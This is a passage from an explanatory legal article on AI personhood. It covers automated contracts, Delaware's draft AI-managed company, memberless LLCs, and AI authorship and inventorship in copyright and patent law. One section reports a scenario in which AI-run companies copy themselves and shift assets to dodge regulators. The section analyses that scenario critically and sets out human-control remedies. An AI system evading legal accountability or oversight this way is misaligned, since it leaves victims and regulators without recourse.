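None of the four enacted bans on AI personhood should affect ordinary contracts made through AI. Utah Code's *Automated transaction* (2026) lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract without human review. This does not conflict with the state's ban, because an electronic agent never needed to be a person. Tennessee's definition of "person" does not affect these contracts either, because when two companies' AI agents trade, the companies are the persons in the transaction.

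If anything, the bans support the existing rules. UETA attributes an AI agent's orders to its user because it treats the software as a tool. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, a user who didn't want to pay for an order could argue that the AI agent had bought the goods for itself.

Ohio's HB 469 would not invalidate these contracts either. Ohio has a version of UETA's section 14, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, and the bill would leave it in place. The bill's ban on AI ownership would not stop an AI agent from spending its user's money, because the money and the goods belong to the user. But the bill's duty to supervise AI systems could cover an agent that places orders, so a company that let its agent buy without supervision might have to honour the contract and also be held responsible for breaking that duty.

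A ban on AI access to bank accounts, which AI Frontiers prefers to a ban on AI personhood, could be more disruptive. An AI agent that cannot reach its user's account cannot pay for anything, so such a law would have to distinguish the user's account from one that the AI system holds for itself.

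## Can an AI system own property or run a company?

An AI system cannot own property, because ownership is a legal right and AI systems are not legal persons. But it can run a business that somebody else owns. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses its stock, sets prices and hires employees. The stock and takings belong to the person or company that owns the shop, and an unhappy customer would have to sue that owner, not Luna.

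Bills in Ohio and Missouri would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding office in a company. Delaware officials, by contrast, have drafted a law for a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage.

### The bars on property and office

Under the Missouri Senate's committee version of SB 1012, AI systems could not own, control or hold title to "any form of property", from real estate to digital assets. The word "control" would not stop a firm from letting software trade shares or move the firm's own money, because the clause denies AI systems a legal status.

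Missouri's bill is less clear about who gets the property instead. It attributes whatever an AI system generates or manages to those "responsible for their development, deployment, or operation", who may be different companies. If a shop uses a chatbot to design T-shirts, the shop operates the system and another company developed it. The bill does not rank their claims. Today the contract between them normally determines who owns the designs, and a court would probably still follow that contract under the bill.

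Ohio's HB 469 and Missouri's bill would also stop AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. Missouri's bill adds that no AI system may have "final decision-making authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment". A fiduciary is someone who must put another's interests first, as directors must for their company. The bill's examples of such matters include financial reporting, "regulatory compliance determinations" and approving major transactions.

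That last example could cause trouble for banks, which use software to block payments to people under sanctions, often before any human looks at the payment. A court might hold that routine checks don't require fiduciary judgment, but the bill's list suggests otherwise. Yet companies could easily comply with the wording of the ban, because a human director who approves everything an AI system recommends still makes the final decision.

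In Delaware, only natural persons can be directors of a corporation. Directors may take advice from an AI system but may not hand the board's decisions over to it. The state's rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. An LLC's owners, called members, can appoint another company as manager.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, draws the same distinction between corporations and other firms. It argues that AI systems would create more economic value as legal persons that could be managers in their own right than as tools. If Delaware made AI systems legal persons, they could probably manage LLCs immediately, but they still could not sit on a corporation's board. A ban on AI personhood would therefore affect LLCs in practice, but only to a limited extent, because a human manager can already promise to do whatever the software decides.

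### A company with no humans in it

Shawn Bayern, a Florida law professor, has argued for about a decade that existing LLC law offers a way around the rules that keep AI systems from owning property or running companies. A human forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs how the company acts. The agreement commits the company to act on a particular program's output. The human then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company is still a legal person, so it can own a building or sue a tenant, and the program controls what it does. The AI system would have no rights of its own but could use nearly all of the company's rights.

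The resignation is the weak step in Bayern's argument, because Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company that has no members unless someone acts to continue it, and many other states have similar rules. The argument works best where the operating agreement can override the rule. In a variation, two LLCs own each other, so each company's only member is the other. A judge could accept this as literally within the statute or decide that no legislature meant to allow it. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

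Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI system probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Her objection does not address Bayern's plan, in which a human forms the company and is removed only later.

Other critics accept that such companies are possible but object to the results. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) summarises a paper by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who expected AI-controlled companies to appear first in criminal enterprises. They would have a corporation's rights to own property, make contracts and spend money on politics, but nobody could punish them effectively.

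Some jurisdictions already let companies rely less on human managers. Since 2021, Wyoming has let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them partly through blockchain software, register as LLCs. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that both laws recognise the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

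Delaware's legislature passed a resolution in 2025 asking the state's AI commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance. The deadline was January 2026, according to Delaware News, the state's press service. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) assigned the drafting to a subcommittee led by Patrick Callahan. The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June.

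It would create a type of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. At first, AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and an AI agent would manage it "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company would be the legal person, and the AI agent would own nothing.

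Patibanda-Sanchez made the public case for the plan with John Nay, who heads Norm Ai, a company that leads the state's partnership with industry on it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that AI agents will do business whatever the law says. They argue that if each agent acts through a registered company with its own money, people who deal with it know whom to sue. They expect the business to move offshore, beyond the reach of courts, if no American state offers such a legal form.

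*How to Count AIs (2026)* makes a similar argument for human-owned, AI-run companies, which it calls "A-corps". A single AI system may run as hundreds of short-lived copies, and someone harmed by one copy may not be able to identify it. A registered company has a stable name and can represent all of them.

This is an advantage, but Callahan overstated it when he told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. Under the electronic-commerce statutes, an AI agent's orders already bind the person or company using it. An AIC would make the business easier to identify but could leave a victim with fewer assets to claim against. Chesterman fears that legal personality for AI would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts", and they could use an AIC that way even though the AI system itself is not the legal person.

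### Who would be responsible for an AIC

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, its "member", which during the trial would have to be another company or a similar body. The draft's chapter on AICs would allow a human member, but that chapter is subject to the one on the sandbox, which admits only entities organised in Delaware and expressly excludes individuals from that term. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member more broadly, as "a person or an entity".

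The draft does require the applicant to name a human point of contact for the state, and the member's representative must also be an individual. Neither role makes its holder liable for what the AI agent does. If the AI agent stopped working, the member would have 30 days to find a replacement and would have to run the company in the meantime.

An AIC could not own another AIC, which blocks the simplest chain of AI-run companies and prevents two of them from owning each other. But nothing in the draft clearly stops an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware LLC, which could then own a second AIC. In the sandbox, officials could refuse the second application. If the trial succeeds, Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the AIC into the state's permanent law, where the loophole would matter much more.

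Under the draft, only the member may sue in the AIC's name to enforce the company's rights. An AI agent could decide that a customer owed money, but it would need the member to take the customer to court. However, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

### Capital, insurance and the liability shield

The member would have to give the AIC enough cash or easily sold securities to make it "adequately capitalized". The AIC would have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $400,000 would need assets of more than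 $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or cash equivalents.

The draft lets an AIC buy insurance for liability connected with someone's role as a member, but does not require the AIC to insure the public against harm. That is a weakness, because a fixed minimum could be plenty for a company that sells software but far too little for one that controls machinery.

The member would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. It would lose that protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. The ordinary rule that a principal is liable for its agent's acts would apply only if the AIC was underfunded when it did the harm. A careless member, for example one that chose an AI agent with a known fault, could still be liable for its own conduct.

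Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz compares it with any LLC's protection for its owners. The comparison is fair for the company's debts, but an LLC is usually managed by people, whom a victim can also sue for their own mistakes, while an AIC is managed by software.

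The shield may be weaker than either of them suggests. The draft also requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $500,000 loses a $5 million lawsuit. On a literal reading, the AIC is no longer adequately capitalized, so the member owes it the shortfall and the winner can collect that money from the member. A court might limit the duty to funding ordinary business, since the drafters clearly meant to protect owners. Legislators should settle this before any company relies on the shield.

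The draft favours victims in claims that depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. An AI agent is presumed to know any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and to have intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The company is presumed to know whatever its AI agent knows. An AIC accused of knowingly selling faulty goods therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that nobody had read the agent's logs.

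### Supervision, disclosure and closure

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may enter the sandbox. Its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or their delegates. An applicant would describe the risks, explain how it would wind down the test, and swear that it could shut off its AI agent. It could also ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the agency that enforces each law could veto the exemption. Criminal and consumer-protection law would apply in full.

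The Chief Justice, who would sit on the committee, might have to withdraw from cases about companies it had approved. The draft sends disputes over an AIC's test transactions to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and appeals from there go to the Supreme Court.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, its registration number, the liability shield and the date the test ends. It would also have to state that the state does not endorse it and explain where to complain. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the phrase it stands for. These disclosures help people who choose to do business with the company, but not a pedestrian knocked down by its delivery robot.

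Read literally, the draft would let AICs in the sandbox sell to companies but not to consumers, a limit its supporters have not emphasised. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals are not entities. A shop like Andon Market would therefore not qualify. Excluding consumers is sensible for a first trial, if the drafters intended it.

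An AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, and the member would have to keep the test's records for at least two years after the trial. The Secretary of State could inspect them, but the public could not, because the draft exempts records submitted to the state from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The committee would publish a final report within six months of the last test, and outside researchers would have to rely largely on it to judge whether the trial had worked.

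Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately and order it dissolved on reasonable suspicion that it had broken the law, gone beyond its approved purpose or harmed the state's residents. The member could appeal to the committee but no further. A creditor or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was underfunded or had no AI agent for 30 days. After dissolution the member would pay the company's debts from its assets and keep what was left.

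### The draft's prospects and the letter from Congress

Quinn reported that no one had introduced the proposal in Delaware's legislature by 19 November 2026. State Representative Cyndie Romer, a member of the subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three fifths of the members of each chamber because it includes a new tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC.

Delaware has a financial interest in passing it. Taxes and fees from companies registered there supply about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". She would also chair the committee that admits companies to the sandbox. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the trial wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm helping to build it.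 Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to have someone else evaluate the results.

In April, when the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, answered "On it!" On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and on industry's part in the state's plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot.

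Since 23 April 2026, Delaware law has barred AI agents and other nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Argentina's company without an owner

In a Financial Times article, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, with no human shareholder, owner or director required. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* summarises the idea, which remains a proposal.

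| Type of company | Who can own it | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | People or companies | A board of natural persons |
| Delaware LLC | People or companies | Its members, or a manager that may be a company |
| Delaware AIC in the sandbox (draft) | One Delaware entity that is not an AIC | An AI agent |
| Milei's non-human corporation (proposal) | No human owner required | AI agents or robots |

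A company's owner puts in the first money, can replace a bad manager, and has something to lose if the company fails. Delaware's draft relies on the owner for all three and would require an AIC without a member to dissolve. A company with no owner would need substitutes, such as compulsory insurance and an official with the power to close it. Otherwise, a court could take whatever the company had left but would have nobody else to pursue.

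An article published by the European Corporate Governance Institute suggests a compromise in which almost fully autonomous companies could be sued and could buy insurance but would have no other rights. That would protect victims better than an uninsured shell company would, but an autonomous company with so few rights could hardly trade. To pay its premiums, it would need at least the right to hold money.

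### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre warn that AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, could escape penalties by multiplying. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to the others and forms new companies to hold them.

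Part of the worry is that an M-corp has less reason to obey the law. People who run an ordinary company may go to prison, whereas an M-corp risks at most a fine or dissolution. Suppose breaking a rule would earn an M-corp $10 million and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, so the M-corp would still expect to profit. If it keeps only $2 million where a court can reach it, the expected loss falls to $200,000. Once the fine exceeds the assets a court can reach, raising it makes no difference.

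Humans already use shell companies in this way, and executives seldom go to prison for what their companies do. Courts can also reverse transfers made to cheat creditors. But a court takes months to trace an asset, and an AI agent might move it again in seconds. Copying the software is also much faster than forming a company, which requires a filing, a fee and usually a local representative. The danger therefore depends heavily on how carefully a registry checks its applicants.

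Delaware's sandbox would be a poor place to try this. Every new product needs its own application, which the committee has to approve before the company can exist. The member must put cash into each AIC. The AIC's registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it, must already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs. A permanent law without the committee would be easier to exploit. Milei's version would be easier still, because a group of ownerless companies might have no human behind it.

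Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. They would create a national register naming the person who supervises each AI agent, and would outlaw AI systems that reason in forms humans cannot follow. They also suggest using anti-money-laundering standards to keep M-corps out of the banking system. They concede they have not worked out how to stop people from selling their names as the responsible human. The rule would need to depend on what that person can actually do, such as halt payments and switch the AI agent off.

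*How to Count AIs* also considers that AI systems might form a new company for each copy. It proposes that courts readily make owners pay when they abuse the corporate form. This can work only if the company has an owner who can be found.

### Would other states recognise a Delaware AIC?

The sandbox offers access to the Delaware market, and its exemptions cover only Delaware's laws. The committee could make agreements with regulators elsewhere to let AICs operate in their territory. But an AIC that sold software online could have customers in Utah on its first day, even without such an agreement.

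American states normally treat a company formed in another state as a legal person and apply its home state's law on who may manage it. Utah's ban would probably not change that, because it covers artificial intelligence and an AIC is a company. If a Utah customer refused to pay, a Utah judge could treat the AIC as the creditor without recognising any rights in its AI agent. Opponents would have one argument, because the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager. A Utah court could not adopt that definition, but it would not need to, since the company would be claiming the money, not its manager.

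Tennessee's definition leads to the same result, because it excludes software and machines but not companies that use them.

The outcome is less certain in Idaho, because its ban also covers "inanimate objects", which could describe a company, and the sentence protecting companies refers to those the state already recognised. The AIC did not exist when the law passed in 2022. Oklahoma's HB 3546, which has a saving clause for existing entities, would raise a similar question if legislators revived it. Legislators could avoid the problem by stating whether the clause protects only the types of company known when the law passed or any company validly formed in another state. Without such wording, a court would probably protect the AIC, since companies from other states are a familiar kind of legal person and excluding the AIC would put the status of every new business form in doubt.

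The Ohio and Missouri bills would create a more direct conflict. Missouri's bars AI managers in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", without limiting this to companies formed in Missouri, and voids their appointment. The AIC would therefore be properly managed under Delaware law but have no manager under Missouri law. It might even try to use the Missouri clause to escape a bad bargain with a supplier there, by arguing that its AI agent had no authority to sign. A court should reject that argument, because the company put the AI agent forward to make the deal and the electronic-commerce rules attribute the deal to the company anyway.

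The US Constitution generally prevents states from blocking trade with out-of-state companies, though states can regulate local business and require companies to register before doing it. States must also honour one another's court judgments. If the Court of Chancery properly ordered an Ohio company to pay an AIC, Ohio's courts would ordinarily have to enforce the order, whatever Ohio's law said about AI managers.

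If an AIC injured someone in Ohio, Ohio law would probably decide whether the AIC was at fault, since under Delaware's draft the usual rules may still point to another state's law on accidents. But under the draft, Delaware law would decide whether the AIC's owner also has to pay. Missouri's bill would allow its courts to hold parent companies liable in some such cases.

A legislature that wants to keep AI-run companies out therefore needs a rule about management, not personhood. It could refuse to register any company for local business unless a named human had the power to stop the company's AI agent and was legally responsible for it. That rule would apply equally to an AIC, a Marshall Islands DAO and a local LLC whose only manager follows a program's instructions.

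## Can an AI system be the author of a work?

No country is known to accept an AI system as the author of a copyrighted work. India came closest in 2020, when its copyright office registered an image called *Suryast* with an AI tool as co-author, but the office issued a notice of withdrawal a year later. A human who makes something with AI can often own the copyright in at least part of it. How much depends on what the human contributed and on which country's law applies.

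### Naming the machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has fought similar cases over patents, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. It generated a picture, and Thaler applied to register the copyright, listing the machine as author and himself as owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

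The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel earlier transfers of the copyright. Anyone transferring a copyright has to sign a document. The Act also mentions authors' nationality and home, and the intentions of people who create a work together. Whenever it mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

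None of these points was decisive by itself. The court noted that many authors have no children, and that nineteenth-century married women wrote copyrighted books although the law did not let them own the copyright. It concluded only that the provisions, read together, make the most sense if authors are human.

Thaler replied that companies can be authors, although they have no spouses and can exist indefinitely. When employees write something as part of their job, the Act says the employer is "considered the author", and the copyright lasts for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The D.C. Circuit answered that "considered" means a human creates the work and the law immediately passes the authorship to the employer. Thaler therefore could not claim the picture as the work of a machine he "employed".

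The Act's fixed term for companies shows that it can cover an author with no lifespan, so the argument from its structure is not conclusive. The history is better evidence that an author must be human. The Copyright Office adopted a rule requiring a human author in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. A commission that Congress had set up to study new technology later compared the computer to a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that does only what a human directs. Although this describes today's AI systems poorly, it is a good guide to what legislators meant by "author" in 1976.

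The court did not decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", also requires them to be human. The Copyright Office thinks it does, and if so, Congress could not make AI systems authors just by amending the Act. The court also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. He had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously, and he raised this argument too late.

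The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law, while the government had urged them not to take the case. Declining an appeal does not mean the justices agree with the lower court. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that they could still take up the question in a later case.

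A Wolters Kluwer commentary on *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the appeals court's decision but expects its practical effect to be "thin". That seems right, because few people want to name an AI system as the author. Most applicants name themselves, and the Copyright Office then has to decide whether they did enough to count as the author.

### How much the human has to do

When an AI system makes the expressive choices in a work, American copyright covers only what the human added, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Someone who uses AI to remove a crowd from a photograph, or to suggest ideas for a song, keeps the full copyright in the result. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material. It required applicants to disclose that material if there was more than a trivial amount.

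The Office's most disputed conclusion is that prompts alone are not enough to make the user an author. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as a set of instructions conveying ideas. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long and detailed but did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled them in. Gemini also left out the detailed wood the Office had asked for and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got an image of a very different cat.

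The Office's view is that revising a prompt many times does not strengthen the user's claim to authorship, because copyright does not reward effort. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the user likes. But the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author of an output if their prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception. Some commenters pointed out that Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint landed, and that wildlife photographers often leave a camera running and wait. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself, and that the photographer chose the angle and exposure.

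The Office limited its conclusion to the technology then generally available. Image generators now follow instructions more closely, so a missing wood panel would be weaker evidence today. The point about the cat's breed still holds, because even a system that followed every instruction would have to fill in whatever the user left out. Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, which further weakens the user's claim to authorship.

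Starting with one's own work is a better way to obtain copyright than prompting. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. But it refused to register *Suryast*, the image from the Indian case. An AI system had made that image by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, which was no longer clearly recognisable.

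A person can also get copyright by creatively selecting and arranging AI-generated material. Kashtanova's earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, got copyright for its text and for the arrangement of words and pictures, but not for the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. Anyone may therefore copy a single picture, but not a whole page.

A third is to edit the output piece by piece. In 2025, Kent Keirsey obtained a registration for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which he made by choosing areas of an AI-generated image and regenerating them one at a time, about 35 times in all. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces. Keirsey discusses registering AI-assisted art in Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

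### The man who wrote 600 prompts

The main court test of the Office's position on prompts is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He refined it through more than 600 prompts, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Office refused to register it because Allen would not exclude the parts Midjourney generated. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) explains that the Office still insists on this exclusion.

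Allen sued in federal court in Colorado. In August 2025 he compared his use of AI to using a camera, and in January 2026 the Office replied that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created, according to the case summary in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The judge had not ruled by 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared.

In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. Allen can fairly complain that photographers today need to do very little to get copyright. A tourist who points a phone at a sunset gets copyright in the photo, while Allen gets none in an image that took hundreds of attempts.

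But the tourist decides where to stand and what to include in the frame, and the camera records what is there, whereas Midjourney generates the scene. The court can learn very little from the number of prompts Allen wrote. His case would be stronger if he could match particular features of the image to particular instructions, because the court could then see which choices were his.

### What legislatures have written

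The Copyright Office advised Congress in 2025 not to change the law, and the US rules still come from the 1976 Act. Some other legislatures have dealt with AI directly.

Italy's general AI law, Law 132 of 2025, added the word "human" to the first article of the country's copyright act, which now protects works of the human intellect. A work made with the help of AI is protected if it results from the author's own intellectual effort. The law rules out an AI author but does not specify how much human effort is enough, so Italian courts will have to decide this, as the US Copyright Office does. Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, also requires a creative contribution from a human.

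Arkansas's HB 1876, which became law in 2025, gives ownership of AI-generated content to the person who provided the input, as long as the content does not infringe anyone else's rights. If an employee provides the input as part of the job, the employer owns the content. Missouri's SB 1012, by contrast, would leave open whether the user or the developer owns AI-generated content.

"Owns" in the Arkansas law means less than it seems to. The federal Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, such as a right to stop strangers from copying a picture. Arkansas could argue that the federal rule covers only "works of authorship", which a purely AI-generated picture is not, but courts have usually rejected similar arguments about other unprotected material, such as facts in a book. The Arkansas law is more likely to matter in a dispute between a user and an AI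 company, or between an employer and a former employee, over who may keep and use the files.

The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act covers works generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the year the work was made. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions. All four laws give the copyright to a person or company, so a legislature can protect AI output without recognising AI authors.

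It is unclear who makes the "arrangements" for an AI-generated picture. The user writes the prompt, but the developer builds and trains the system. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, an English judge held that the game's designer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. Someone who writes a detailed prompt contributes much more than that player did, but someone who types three words may not. English law also protects a picture only if it is original, and judges now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation. A work without a human author can hardly meet that test, so section 9(3) may protect nothing.

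The British government kept the rule in 2022, saying it was unclear whether removing it would help or harm innovation. It consulted again from December 2024, and in March 2026 it proposed to end protection for works with no human author. Works that people create with AI's help would keep their ordinary copyright. The change needs an Act of Parliament.

### One image in three countries

Suppose an illustrator called Ana wants a picture of a fox in a lighthouse for a book cover. She could make it in three ways:

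- She types "a fox in a lighthouse at dusk" and takes the first result.
- She revises a detailed prompt 200 times, adjusts the settings and picks the best image.
- She draws the fox and the lighthouse by hand, has an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic painting, and repaints the fox's face herself.

The three pictures might look almost identical. A company then prints the picture on T-shirts without asking her.

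| Ana's input | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short prompt | No copyright | Possibly 50 years under section 9(3), though perhaps not for Ana | Probably no copyright |
| 200 revised prompts | No copyright, unless Allen's argument succeeds | Possibly ordinary copyright, otherwise as above | Probably copyright, if she can prove her choices |
| Her own drawing and repainting | Copyright in what she drew and repainted | Ordinary copyright | Copyright |

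The second row differs most because of a 2023 Beijing Internet Court decision, *Li v. Liu*, which held that a man who made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion was its author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he chose more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court saw his personal expression in those choices. Japan's official guidelines also count the number of attempts as a factor, but the U.S. Copyright Office considers that number irrelevant.

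*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, so Ana should not rely on it too heavily. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang denied copyright in Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer had not shown enough creative input. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim that year from a user who had no original records of how he had made his picture. Ana would therefore need to save her prompts and drafts as she works.

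In the third row, Ana could stop the American T-shirts if they reproduced her fox, but not if they copied only the glow of the lamp or the texture of the sea and the AI system had added those. Each country applies its own copyright law, so a seller in Ohio could be free to print the picture from 200 prompts while a seller in Beijing had to pay Ana for it.

### Does copyright need to reward AI output?

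The usual justification for requiring a human author is that copyright exists to encourage people to create. A novelist may spend three years on a book that anyone could copy in a second, so the law gives the novelist a temporary monopoly. The D.C. Circuit observed that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so a monopoly would not make them produce more. It added that Congress could reconsider if someone builds a machine that does.

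Thaler objected that the people who build and operate AI systems do respond to incentives. The objection is reasonable, since copyright in a film is meant to motivate the studio rather than its equipment. Whether it succeeds depends on whose investment would go unrewarded without copyright.

Developers do not seem to need copyright in their systems' output as a reward. They can patent their inventions, keep their methods secret, claim copyright in their code and charge for access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Copyright Office that the hope of copyright in the output drives "very little to no innovation in generative AI". The industry has grown enormously in the United States without this protection. Britain has offered it since 1988, and the British government found no clear sign that it helped, although this is weak evidence because hardly anyone has relied on the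 rule.

Users have a better case, but often not a strong one. If a picture costs a few cents to generate, its maker can earn that back before anyone copies it. Expensive projects usually involve human scripts, editing and selection, all of which copyright covers. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is protected as a whole. Someone like Allen, who spends weeks on a single image and adds little that the law recognises, loses out. A firm that pays for thousands of computer-generated designs and publishes them unedited would too.

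A legislature could help such users without calling them authors. Since 2023, Ukraine has granted a separate 25-year right in computer-generated works that lack a human author. The United States created a similar right for semiconductor designs in 1984. The Copyright Office rejected the idea for AI output because it feared that large amounts of protected AI material would crowd out human work. Universal Music had told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks already threatened to dilute musicians' royalties.

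The flood of AI-generated pictures is a real problem, but it came even though the pictures have no copyright protection, and free pictures compete with illustrators too. The human-authorship rule helps illustrators mainly when a client wants to own the result. A games company that needs to stop others from copying its hero has a reason to hire an illustrator such as Ana, while a café that needs a poster does not. The rule also affects music payments in the United States, where songs without a human author do not qualify for the licence under which streaming services pay songwriters. In principle, none of that money is paid for those songs.

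The Office generally relies on applicants to disclose AI-generated material, so someone who hides it may obtain a registration for the whole work. That registration can fail later, when a person accused of copying asks in court how the owner made the work.

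## Can an AI system be an inventor?

South Africa is the only country known to have granted a patent that names an AI system as the inventor, and its patent office does not check who made the invention. Elsewhere, the courts and patent offices that have ruled on the question now require the inventor to be human. People can still patent inventions they make with AI, but courts have said little about how much of the inventing a person must do.

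### Why the inventor's name matters

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Numbered sentences called claims define what the patent covers, and an inventor is someone who came up with the subject of at least one claim. Someone who only paid for the research or followed a colleague's instructions is not an inventor.

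The right to a patent belongs first to the inventor. A company usually owns its employees' patents because they have signed their rights over to it or because the law transfers those rights. An AI system has no rights to sign over, so its owner cannot get a patent that way.

In the United States, naming the wrong inventor can also make a patent invalid. The owner can often correct the mistake by adding an inventor who was left out, but if a machine came up with the invention, there is no human inventor to add. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that humans came up with, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The firm infers this from *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which did not involve AI.

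### A food container and the word "individual"

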